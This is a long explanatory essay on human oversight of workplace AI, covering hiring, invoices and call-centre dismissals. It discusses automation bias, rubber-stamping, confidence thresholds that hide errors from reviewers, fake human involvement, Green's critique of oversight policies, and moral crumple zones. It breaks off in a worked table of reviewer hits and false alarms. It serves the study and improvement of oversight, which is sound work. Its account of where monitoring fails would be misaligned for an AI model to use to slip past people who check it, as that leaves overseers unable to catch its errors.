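# Human in the Loop at Work: What Overseeing AI Requires and Whose Knowledge It Needs

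## What "human in the loop" means at work

A human in the loop is a person who must act, usually by approving or deciding, before the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes effect. Companies that use AI to screen job applicants or pay invoices often promise to have one, and lawmakers in the European Union and the United Kingdom have written human involvement into their rules on automated decisions. The phrase comes from control engineering, where it described a person who steered a machine. In offices and call centres it now covers very different arrangements. One employee may read every case in full, while another sees a screen of totals and a stop button.

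Using AI to rank job applicants involves all the relevant parties. A software company, the *developer*, builds the ranking tool, and the employer, the *deployer*, buys and uses it. A hiring manager looks at the scores and chooses whom to interview. She is a *reviewer*, someone who checks individual AI outputs, and when she rejects or changes one, that is an *override*. The broader term *overseer* covers anyone with an assigned duty to watch over the system, including people who never open a single application. The applicant, whose job is at stake, usually sees neither the score nor the manager.

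Employers want such tools because of the volume of applications they receive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, describes in its *Key findings* (2026) a company that receives around 10,000 applications in its annual recruitment drive for 100 apprentice and graduate roles. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one manager more than 800 hours.

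### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a circuit in which a sensor measures something, a controller compares the reading with a goal, an actuator (a motor, a valve, a rudder) acts, and the sensor measures the result. Someone who steers a boat by compass closes such a circuit by reading the heading and moving the tiller, which turns the boat and changes the next reading. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, treated the human operator as one component of a closed-loop control system and described that component with engineering models. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020), the engineer Thomas Sheridan divided the history of his field into three fifteen-year phases starting in 1940. He placed models of the whole loop, including the operator, in the middle phase, so roughly 1955 to 1970.

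Computers then took over the inner part of the circuit. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator on the surface might tell an arm to take a nut off a bolt, and a computer would handle the small movements while the operator watched, corrected the instructions or took over by hand. Sheridan called this supervisory control. In his definition, which Rahwan (2017) quotes in *Society-in-the-Loop*, the operator programs the computer from time to time and continually receives information from it, and the computer closes the loop with the task.

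Sheridan and Verplank also drew up a ten-level scale of how much a computer decides. A blog post, *Human In The Loop Required. Or was that On the Loop?*, highlights levels five and six. At level five the computer acts only if the operator approves, while at level six it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects in time. Most later definitions are based on that difference.

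Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace today's usage to three fields, each with its own idea of the person's role. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. A pilot watches the autopilot and takes over when something goes wrong. Cockpit researchers worried early on that pilots would watch for so long that they lost track of the aircraft. One remedy was "management by consent", which requires the pilot's involvement and so preserves some awareness. Billings described it for NASA in 1991, and Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recall it in *Humanwashing*.

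In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human in the loop authorises the weapon to fire. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguished three kinds of weapon. Human-in-the-loop weapons fire only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can fire by themselves, but an operator watches and can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that the United States Department of Defense directive used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" for much the same category as human-on-the-loop weapons.

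Machine learning gave the phrase another meaning, in which the person supplies data. Workers label images so that a model can learn from them, and in Rahwan's example, anyone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop of a learning system. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) adds the people who score chatbot answers for OpenAI, a training step that engineers call reinforcement learning from human feedback. All these people improve a system, but none of them checks its decision about a particular applicant.

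Technology executives now use "human in the loop" in all its earlier senses. Axios found them using it for people who give a chatbot its instructions and for people who check its finished work. They also used it for the moments when an AI agent (a system that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out in many steps with software tools) hands control back to its user, for example to enter payment details. Employees therefore learn little from a company's promise to keep humans in the loop.

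### In, on and out of the loop, and in command

The simplest way to tell the terms apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing.

| Term | If the person does nothing | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | The output has no effect | No rejection goes out until a manager confirms it |
| Human on the loop | The output takes effect | Rejections go out every evening; a manager watches and can hold them back |
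| Human out of the loop | The output takes effect, and nobody is watching | The tool emails rejections by itself |
| Human in command | It depends on the rules this person has set | A director decides whether to use the tool at all, for which jobs and with what pass mark |

The last row, human in command, concerns a different kind of choice from the others. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a higher-level perspective, in which people determine how the AI functions overall. A director can therefore be in command of a tool even if no human sees its individual decisions.

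Definitions of human in the loop vary. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) adds the condition that actions must come slowly enough for the person to know the state of the system and evaluate the recommendation before approving it. This suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. An expert group of the European Commission used looser wording in 2019. According to a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the group described a "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle" and thought that in many cases this was either impossible or not necessarily desirable. Because this definition requires only the ability to intervene, a manager who could open every application but opens none would meet it and fail the one in the table.

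A person on the loop can also be out of it in practice. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, and its operator has a veto. P. W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare quoted by Human Rights Watch, put the time for an override at half a second and thought that few operators would challenge "the better judgment of the machine." Human Rights Watch calls a weapon fully autonomous if it can pick its own targets and supervision is this limited, even if it has an operator.

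The reluctance that Singer describes is called automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A hiring manager shows it if she reads a strong application but rejects the applicant only because the score next to it is red. More time would not necessarily help her, because she already had the evidence and gave the score more weight.

### The humanwashing objection

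Wilson and colleagues argue that the AI systems that make or recommend decisions at work have no loop for anyone to be in. In Sheridan's circuit, information flows from the sensors to the controller, instructions flow back to the actuators, and the path returns to where it began. A ranking tool, by contrast, takes in CVs, test answers and the employer's criteria, and produces a score. The score leads to an email, and nothing routinely goes back to the sources of that information.

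They think an everyday idiom has made the confusion worse. A colleague who asks to stay in the loop wants information and does not expect to have to act on it, whereas a person in a control loop routinely acts. A company can keep a person informed, call this "human in the loop", and let its customers assume that the person has control. Wilson and colleagues call this *humanwashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, meaning language that presents a system in the best possible light without disclosing its drawbacks. Companies also have a legal motive to do this, since some protections apply only to decisions that no human took part in.

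Practitioners have noticed the same thing. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* (2026), Dan Leiva, who founded an AI advisory firm, complains that people in companies say "human in the loop" the way they say "sign this form", and then nobody reads the form. The ICO, a UK regulator, provides better evidence in *Recruitment rewired* (2026), which draws on material from more than 30 employers. Most of them thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. According to the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement*, the tools were in practice making decisions by themselves, since hiring managers often seemed unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

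The employers had volunteered and the ICO was not conducting an audit, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers in general. "Humanwashing" is also an imperfect word for it, because the term suggests an intention to mislead, and many of these employers seem to have believed what they said. That may be more worrying, because an organisation that believes its own mistaken claim has no reason to check it.

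The objection that there is no loop holds for most workplace systems, but not all. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, shows its recruiters a list of AI-recommended candidates for each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers (2026) report in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* that Jobindex trained the recommender on candidates' positive and negative responses to recruiters who contacted them, so outcomes do feed back into this system. Wilson and colleagues accept that learning can form a real loop, but answer that nobody designs learning loops to provide oversight. That seems right, because a candidate's refusal may improve later recommendations but does nothing for a candidate the recruiter never saw.

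"Human in the loop" is still meaningful only as a claim about a workflow's default, which is whether an output can take effect before a person acts. An outsider can check this, if necessary by seeing whether decisions still go out while the reviewer is away. Wilson and colleagues consider it sensible to ask of any design whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs an instruction to proceed. But knowing the default isn't enough to establish what the person sees or has the power to change.

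### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues offer a way to make that last point exact, using the *oracle machine* from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can and cannot compute. An oracle machine does its own computing but can query an outside source, the oracle, at certain points and continue with the answer. In their version, the AI workflow is the machine and the person is the oracle. They count the *real queries*, the points where a different answer from the person could change the final output. Pressing stop does not count, because it produces no output.

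The count yields three kinds of set-up. Write *x* for the case in hand:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The machine computes some result *g(x)* by itself, and the person can let it through or halt it. In their example, a route planner shows a driver one route, which she takes or ignores.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one, at the end. The machine works out a question *q(x)*, the person gives an answer *h(q(x))*, and that answer is the output. The planner shows several routes ("fastest", "most fuel efficient") and the driver picks one. Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
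- **Involved interaction** has more than one, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when, with whom and carrying what, and may end up suggesting the train or a different day. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

This classification groups cases differently from the one in the table. A clerk who must approve every payment but cannot change the amount or the payee is in the loop, since no money moves without her. Under this classification, though, she only monitors, because all she can do is stop a payment. The classification can also understate how much a person does. Jobindex recruiters may skip the AI's list, and whether or not they use it, they go on to search a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand. Kaya and Bogers found that they view about 106 CVs per job on average and contact 23 people. Because the recommender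 hands over its results only once, this counts as endpoint action, although the recruiter does most of the work. Real queries measure how far the machine's computation depends on the person, not how much effort or care the person puts in.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where safety matters. A person whom the system consults throughout can correct it before it produces a bad result, and has more chances to use her own judgement. They argue formally that a machine that may consult a human oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that may consult the same oracle only once.

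The weak point is the comparison of a person to a mathematical oracle, which always answers correctly and never tires. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge the difference. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a row are formally equivalent to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> (more than a million) options, but no human could use such a list. Accountability also suffers, they argue, because the more often work passes back and forth, the harder it becomes to say whose decision it was. And a determined designer can fake human involvement, for instance by asking the person something the machine could answer just as well (they suggest "What is 1+1?"), or by asking a serious question and ignoring the reply.

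### The main arrangements

Most workplaces mix several arrangements, often within one process. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* (2026) describes a typical case. A tool scores every applicant, and those below a pass mark receive a pre-written rejection by email. The tool ranks the rest. Hiring managers invite the top-ranked applicants to interview and reject the others manually, without considering every application. They then choose from the people they interviewed. This employer could truthfully say that a person chose who got the job, even though nobody considered some of the rejected applicants.

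In the most demanding arrangement, a reviewer approves every output. She sees the AI's suggestion before it takes effect, ideally with the material behind it, and can accept it or decide differently. In the ICO's example of good practice, from *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter reviews all the scores, profiles and interview responses, can also consult the CVs, and then decides on each candidate.

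Its bad example uses a very similar tool, which marks each score red, amber or green. The manager can open every response and was trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them, so she reviews the green candidates but rubber-stamps the red scores. Nothing in the software distinguishes the two examples, so a description of it cannot show which one an employer resembles.

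Monitoring with a stop button requires less of the person, at least in theory. She watches the system while it runs, sees its general state and can halt it. Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as this kind of set-up. An employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. By the time of the crash, the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes without her having to do anything. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her, and gave its first warning with 0.2 seconds left. The driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone, but even an attentive driver who relied on the warning would have had only about as much time as a person needs to react.

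Office versions of the stop button are slower and have a different weakness. They protect reasonably well against a breakdown but very poorly against scattered individual errors. A manager who watches a dashboard of rejections per hour will notice if the number suddenly triples, but not if the tool misjudges one applicant, because the dashboard doesn't show individual applicants.

Many organisations instead send a reviewer only the cases where the system's output is uncertain. Chiodo and colleagues list this as an existing design pattern called "active moderation", in which people do the task wherever the AI cannot do it reliably. Call centres do this when an AI agent passes an unusual call to an employee. At the technology services company Cognizant, according to TechTarget, one agent sometimes inspects another's work and flags the transactions that a human must see. More commonly, the system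 gives each output a confidence score. Cases that score below a threshold go to a person, and the rest pass automatically.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a day. Software reads each one, matches it to an order and gives the match a confidence score. On a normal day, 800 pass automatically and 200 go to a reviewer. If 1% of the 800 are wrong, 8 errors a day go unreviewed, or about 2,000 in a year of 250 working days.

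Now suppose that 10% of the doubtful invoices are also wrong, which adds 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 15 of them leaves 5, so the company pays 13 faulty invoices that day. Better training, more experience or greater care could remove at most those 5. Even a perfect reviewer could not catch the other 8. She also can't infer much about them from the invoices she reviews, where one in ten is wrong, because the software picked those invoices for being doubtful.

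The routing rule determines which invoices the reviewer can oversee, so this company has a human in the loop for only 200 of its 1,000 daily invoices. Whoever set the threshold made the most important oversight decision in the process, perhaps without realizing it. Raising the threshold until 400 invoices a day go to the reviewer would cut her time per invoice from 2.4 minutes to 1.2 in an eight-hour day. She would then see some of the 8 hidden errors, but only those with middling confidence scores. If the software misreads the currency on a new supplier's form and scores the result at 99%, no workable threshold will catch the error.

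One way to check the 800 invoices is for a reviewer to draw a random sample after they have gone through and examine each one as if it were new. With a 5% sample, she would check 40 a day. Since only 8 of the 800 are wrong, her sample would contain no errors on about two days in three. Over a month of 20 working days, she would find around 8 errors out of 160. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for correcting invoices, but it takes little time and is a fairly good way to learn that the error rate is somewhere near 1% and what sort of invoice goes wrong. That knowledge only matters if the reviewer can get the threshold or the software changed.

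Appeals also bring the overseer cases that passed automatically, but only after the outcome has taken effect and only if somebody complains. She can usually reverse the outcome for that person. Complaints tend to reveal only the errors that hurt the person affected. A supplier who received too little will write in, but one who received too much may well keep quiet. In hiring, a good applicant whom the tool rejected might appeal, but a poor applicant will not complain about being ranked too high.

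To appeal, a person also has to know there is something to contest. According to the *Key findings*, many employers in the ICO's evidence had standard procedures for challenging a recruitment decision. But many also failed to tell candidates properly about automated decisions, because they did not think they were making any. An applicant who assumes a manager has read her answers has no particular reason to ask for a human review.

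## What a human check is for and what it needs

A person who asks for a human review may want the employer to correct a mistake, explain itself, or just listen. The employer may have other aims, including some it would not make public. According to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely say what they want that person to do. The paper lists nine purposes that person might serve, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy.

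### One dismissal, nine purposes

Suppose a call centre uses software to score every employee from 0 to 100, based on call length, the number of calls completed and customer ratings. If someone stays below 40 for three months, the software recommends dismissal, which a human resources (HR) manager must confirm. One employee scores 31. In January his supervisor moved him to the complaints line, where calls take twice as long, but the software still compares him with colleagues who take orders.

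| Purpose | What the check would do here | What the HR manager would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the decision | Notice the transfer and cancel the dismissal | What work he did in those months and how the software arrives at a score |
| Cope with a failure | Judge staff by hand if the scoring breaks down | How to assess performance without a score |
| Justify the decision | Give him reasons that he can contest | What pulled the score down and what counts as a fair reason |
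| Respect his dignity | Hear him before deciding | His account of events |
| Bear accountability | Give him someone who answers for the decision | As much as correction requires, if the blame is to be fair |
| Slow the process | Hold every dismissal for a week | Nothing in particular |
| Stand in for a remedy | Show that the company has done something about worries over AI | Nothing |
| Preserve a job | Keep the HR manager employed | Nothing |
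| Link people and software | Enter the data and tell him the result | How to translate the software's terms |

Correction by itself covers three kinds of problem. If the software credited a colleague's calls to him, the score is factually wrong. In the case of the transfer, the arithmetic is right but the score doesn't fit his situation. Crootof and colleagues compare this to a medical tool that assumes blood transfusions are an option for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. If customers give lower ratings to employees with a foreign accent, the score is unfair even though it reflects the ratings accurately.

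The HR manager needs different knowledge for each. She could find the misplaced calls in the call logs. She would recognise the effect of the transfer if she had *workforce context*, knowledge of how the work is really done, including tasks, staffing and workload. With *domain context*, knowledge of the field and its standards, she might realise that three months of customer ratings are thin evidence for a dismissal. *Case context* means facts about this particular person that may be missing from the data, such as an illness in February. But however much she knows, she will probably never see the accent problem in a single file, because it only appears when someone compares the ratings of many employees.

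A check can serve one purpose and fail another. Suppose the manager spends an hour explaining to the employee exactly which figures lowered his score, but company rules do not let her change the outcome. Crootof and colleagues hold that justifying a decision requires insight into it but not the power to change it, so the meeting justifies the decision but does not correct it. Suppose instead she notices the transfer, cancels the dismissal and never mentions it to him. She has corrected the decision, but he has had no explanation or hearing.

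Whether the powerless meeting respects his dignity depends on what dignity is taken to require. On a strong view, the presence of a human is itself a mark of respect. On a weaker view, which Crootof and colleagues find easier to accept, the human he meets must do something useful for him, such as considering his circumstances or letting him contest the result. A meeting that can't change anything does rather poorly by that standard.

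Employers can also claim one purpose for a human check while pursuing another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have a reason to say that they catch errors. A human explanation can also make a decision look better than it is. Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw legal decisions as less legitimate when AI played a larger part in them. So adding a person may make a decision more acceptable even if the reasons that person gives are false.

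Most people think of a human check as a way to correct errors, and an American example suggests both the value and the limits of such checks. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse claimants of fraud. An audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong when the system worked without human involvement, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole difference. Even if they do, a check that leaves 44% of fraud accusations wrong is a very poor one.

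### Four conditions for an overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the purpose of reducing risk and propose four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it. She needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of her situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on an action and follow through. She also needs *fitting intentions*, which means she wants to do the job properly, with due regard for everyone's interests.

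An HR manager who meets all four conditions learns of the transfer, sees why it matters and cancels the dismissal. Taking away one condition at a time shows what each contributes:

- Without causal power, she clicks "disagree" and the dismissal goes ahead, because her click only adds a line to a log that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. They distinguish it from a real option that is merely unattractive, such as cancelling the dismissal and then having to defend this to an angry director.
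- Without epistemic access, she sees a score of 31 and a red flag but no mention of the transfer, and approves the dismissal in good faith. She would not need perfect knowledge to avoid this. She could know nothing about the statistics behind the score and still know enough to save his job.
- Without self-control, she has the transfer note open in front of her, but it is the end of a long day of near-identical files and she doesn't take it in. Sterz and colleagues think that if a job is so dull that a normal person's mind must wander, oversight fails.
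- Without fitting intentions, she reads the note, understands it and confirms the dismissal anyway, because her bonus depends on cutting staff costs.

The last case can arise even when the overseer has good character. Sterz and colleagues describe an HR manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and invite only the best candidates. Her two duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper. Paperwork can have a similar effect. An overseer who must explain her decisions may take more care, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let doubtful outputs pass.

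Sterz and colleagues also argue that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the manager with the bonus is responsible for the dismissal, but the manager with the dead button isn't. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, fits this idea. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash than participants who had one.

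The weakness of the account is the word "sufficient", which appears in the definitions of both causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't say how much is enough, because a factory robot and an admissions tool need different things. So the four conditions are better for finding faults than for certifying that an arrangement works, since it is much easier to show that a button doesn't work than to show that a manager knows enough.

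### Three grades of success and three layers

Markus Langer and Kevin Baum from that team also contributed to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a broader framework. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has assigned and trained these people, so a colleague who happens to notice the transfer isn't an overseer.

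The four conditions describe the overseer, but under this framework, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three grades of success. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. *Error detection* requires her to recognise inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them. *Synergy* also requires her to leave good outputs unchanged, so that she and the system do better together than either would alone, a result other researchers call complementarity.

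Suppose the call centre's software recommends 100 dismissals and 20 of them are wrong. The manager catches 12 of the 20, which is respectable error detection. But if she also cancels 15 of the 80 justified dismissals, she ends up with 23 wrong outcomes, more than if she had stayed at home. If she wrongly cancels only 3, the total falls to 11. That is synergy, provided that she would have made more than 11 mistakes working without the software. (A plain count treats a wrongful dismissal and an undeserved reprieve as equally bad, which few employees would accept.)

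The framework also divides oversight into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight, such as the HR manager's, deals with single outputs. *Systemic* oversight looks at many outputs together and changes the system or the way people use it. An analyst might notice that everyone on the complaints line scores badly and have the software compare them only with each other. *Compliance* oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer would take up the suspicion about accents.

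This account is wider than the earlier one. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer may also monitor system performance or make engineering decisions, but that these tasks are not part of human oversight. The wider view seems more useful for workplaces. When the HR manager spots the transfer, she helps one employee, but without the analyst's change, the next person to move to complaints will have the same problem. The wider view also partly answers the objection by Wilson and colleagues that workplace AI has no loop, because Gaube and colleagues model oversight itself as a control loop.

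That loop only closes if people in the different layers tell each other what they find. In a worked example on hiring, Gaube and colleagues imagine software that transcribes and scores video interviews. Poor audio of a non-native speaker can garble the transcript and lower the score. The hiring manager can hear this in a single recording, but a technician has to find out whether it happens to a whole group of applicants, and a compliance officer has to judge whether the pattern is unfair. Writing out the arrangement also revealed that two formally designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The framework is therefore a good way to work out who should know what. Gaube and colleagues applied it to four such cases, which shows that people can use it, but not that organisations cause less harm when they do.

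### How time limits the check

A reviewer who works for eight hours without a break can spend 9.6 minutes on each case if she has 50, but only about 58 seconds if she has 500. Few companies dismiss 500 people a day, but rejected job applications and suspended delivery accounts can easily reach that number.

Suppose the HR manager spends four minutes reading a file and five phoning the supervisor, who tells her about the transfer. She can just about do this for 50 cases a day. With 500, she has time for little more than the score and the software's stated reasons, so her check relies almost entirely on information the software already had. Even if she knows the call centre better than anyone else in the company, her knowledge will hardly matter. The company would need ten managers like her to give all 500 cases the longer check.

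She could divide her time unevenly, spending 20 seconds on each of 450 cases and 6.6 minutes on each of the other 50. But she would have to choose those 50 at a glance, and the employee on the complaints line would look like any other poor performer.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put experts in a similar position. They gave psychologists and computer scientists two exercises with 41 AI-graded student answers each, and 20 minutes to check the grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about focusing on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers chose the time limit and wanted ideas for better software, so the workshops don't measure accuracy. But the results suggest that conscientious people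 will attempt a full check even when they don't have enough time for one.

Employers have a reason to keep checks short, because time spent checking reduces the time saved. If a manager needs 12 minutes to decide a case from scratch and 9.6 minutes to check the software's answer, the software saves a fifth of her time. To save 90%, her employer would have to limit the check to 72 seconds. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that general-purpose AI can deliver its promised gains only to the extent that human oversight is relaxed. It considers narrow tools more manageable, because the person only has to decide whether a score makes sense in the wider context. But if a general-purpose system writes the whole assessment of an employee, checking it properly means going back to the records and redoing much of the analysis.

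*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approval of every decision "degrades into rubber-stamping under throughput". As a compromise, it recommends individual approval only for decisions above a certain value or affecting vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. Every dismissal would then need individual approval, but the employer would have to admit that nobody reviews the other cases one by one.

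### Green's argument against oversight policies

The most influential criticism of human oversight goes beyond poor working conditions. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them laws or bills. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Policies allow governments to use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that people oversee them, which assumes that people can.
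2. Most of the evidence indicates that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe without making them safe.
4. They also shift blame from the officials and vendors responsible for an algorithm to the employees who operate it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as their main protection.

Of the 41 policy documents Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, so even a token human role may be enough to avoid the restriction. Another 14 require human discretion. The other 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

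The second premise rests mainly on experiments that measure how often reviewers catch errors, which need separate treatment. Green adds evidence from working institutions. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from algorithmic advice quite freely, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Discretion can therefore add errors as well as remove them. "Cannot reliably" is a fair summary, although Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

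Green's main example of false reassurance is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that cannot change any sentence is useless, and that if it can, the court's worries about errors and due process remain. This is a strong objection to the court's reasoning. The case is weaker evidence for his general claim, because it shows that officials cite human oversight when they defend an algorithm, but not that they would otherwise have given the algorithm up.

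A case in Detroit illustrates the claim about blame. Police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and so did the police chief, who cited sloppy investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed. By his own admission, the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have done better, but he had not chosen the system.

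### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and, indirectly, of the people who designed and bought it.

Her main historical case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Similarly, soon after the Uber crash in Arizona, the local police chief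 suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that, in addition to the software's errors, the car's own safety features did not work while Uber's system was driving.

In an office, the call centre employee might sue, and the company might reply that the software only makes recommendations and that the HR manager made the decision. If the manager had 58 seconds and a file that didn't mention the transfer, she lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require for moral responsibility. Their conditions help distinguish a crumple zone from deserved blame, which is useful because a careless operator would also claim to have been set up to fail.

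It is uncertain how common the pattern is. Elish analysed a few famous accidents and includes a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident.

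Experiments on blame have produced mixed results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when her teammate was an AI than when it was a human. This supports Elish. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, reviews conflicting results on self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated driver less when it and a human both made mistakes, while Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more. Employees who confirm AI outputs therefore run a real risk of being blamed, but it is not certain that they will be.

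### Redesign or proof in advance

Green accepts part of the obvious reply that he has shown how badly organisations design oversight, and that they should design it better. For example, asking reviewers for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion can help, and he thinks research could find further improvements. Sterz and colleagues recommend the same technique, although they note that users like such systems less.

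Green gives three reasons to doubt that redesign can be enough, one of which is a mismatch of skills. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. This argument is convincing as long as the staff and the algorithm work from the same facts. But the HR manager who knows about the transfer doesn't need to predict better than the software, because she has a fact that it lacks. Green would answer that people give too much weight to whatever an algorithm highlights, so she may know about the transfer and still defer to the 31. Much of the case for putting knowledgeable people in the loop depends on whether their extra knowledge outweighs this tendency to defer.

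He also objects that oversight policies are meant to provide both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, which conflict. An organisation can ease this conflict, though probably not remove it, by stating what the check is for and which facts should outweigh the score. For instance, the call centre could decide that scores from the first six months after a transfer cannot count towards a dismissal.

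The remaining objection is that even perfect oversight would lend respectability to systems that nobody should use, and redesign cannot answer it. For example, if employees regard the scoring of every call as oppressive surveillance, a flawless review of the scores only makes the surveillance harder to challenge.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify an algorithm in writing before using it. He does not want to remove the human and let algorithms decide alone. The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion, as dismissals surely do, people should make it mainly or entirely themselves, and even a trustworthy algorithm should play a part only if rigorous research shows a benefit. The agency must also test the proposed oversight in experiments,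 first with laypeople and then with the professionals who will do the job, and keep monitoring it after adoption. Finally, the public or an elected body must approve the plan. He models this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

Supporters of redesign could agree with nearly all of this, but they differ from Green on the burden of proof. They would improve the check while the algorithm is in use, whereas he would assume that the check fails until the agency has shown that it works. His position seems better for decisions that can take away people's livelihoods, because employees would otherwise suffer the consequences of a faulty check while it was being improved.

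His proposal concerns governments, and a private call centre has no city council to approve its plans, but it could still run the test. It might take 200 old files, add known types of errors, including some forgotten transfers, and have HR managers review them at the pace it intends to set. If they miss most of the transfers at 58 seconds per file but find them at nine minutes, the company will have learned how much time a working check needs. The test wouldn't show whether employees feel heard, so the company would have to ask them.

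## How often reviewers catch AI errors

If a call centre plants errors in 200 old files, it can count how many its HR managers find. It also has to count the correct recommendations they change, because a manager who rejects every recommendation will find every error but is no use as a check.

### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is a wrong output, whether inaccurate or unfair. Rejecting a wrong output is a *hit*, accepting one is a *miss*, and rejecting a correct output is a *false alarm*. A reviewer's hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs she rejects, and her false-alarm rate *F* is the share of correct outputs she rejects.

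Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly changes 5% of the correct answers.

| | 20 wrong answers | 980 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| She changes the answer | 12 hits | 49 false alarms |
| She lets it pass | 8 misses | 931 correct answers left alone |

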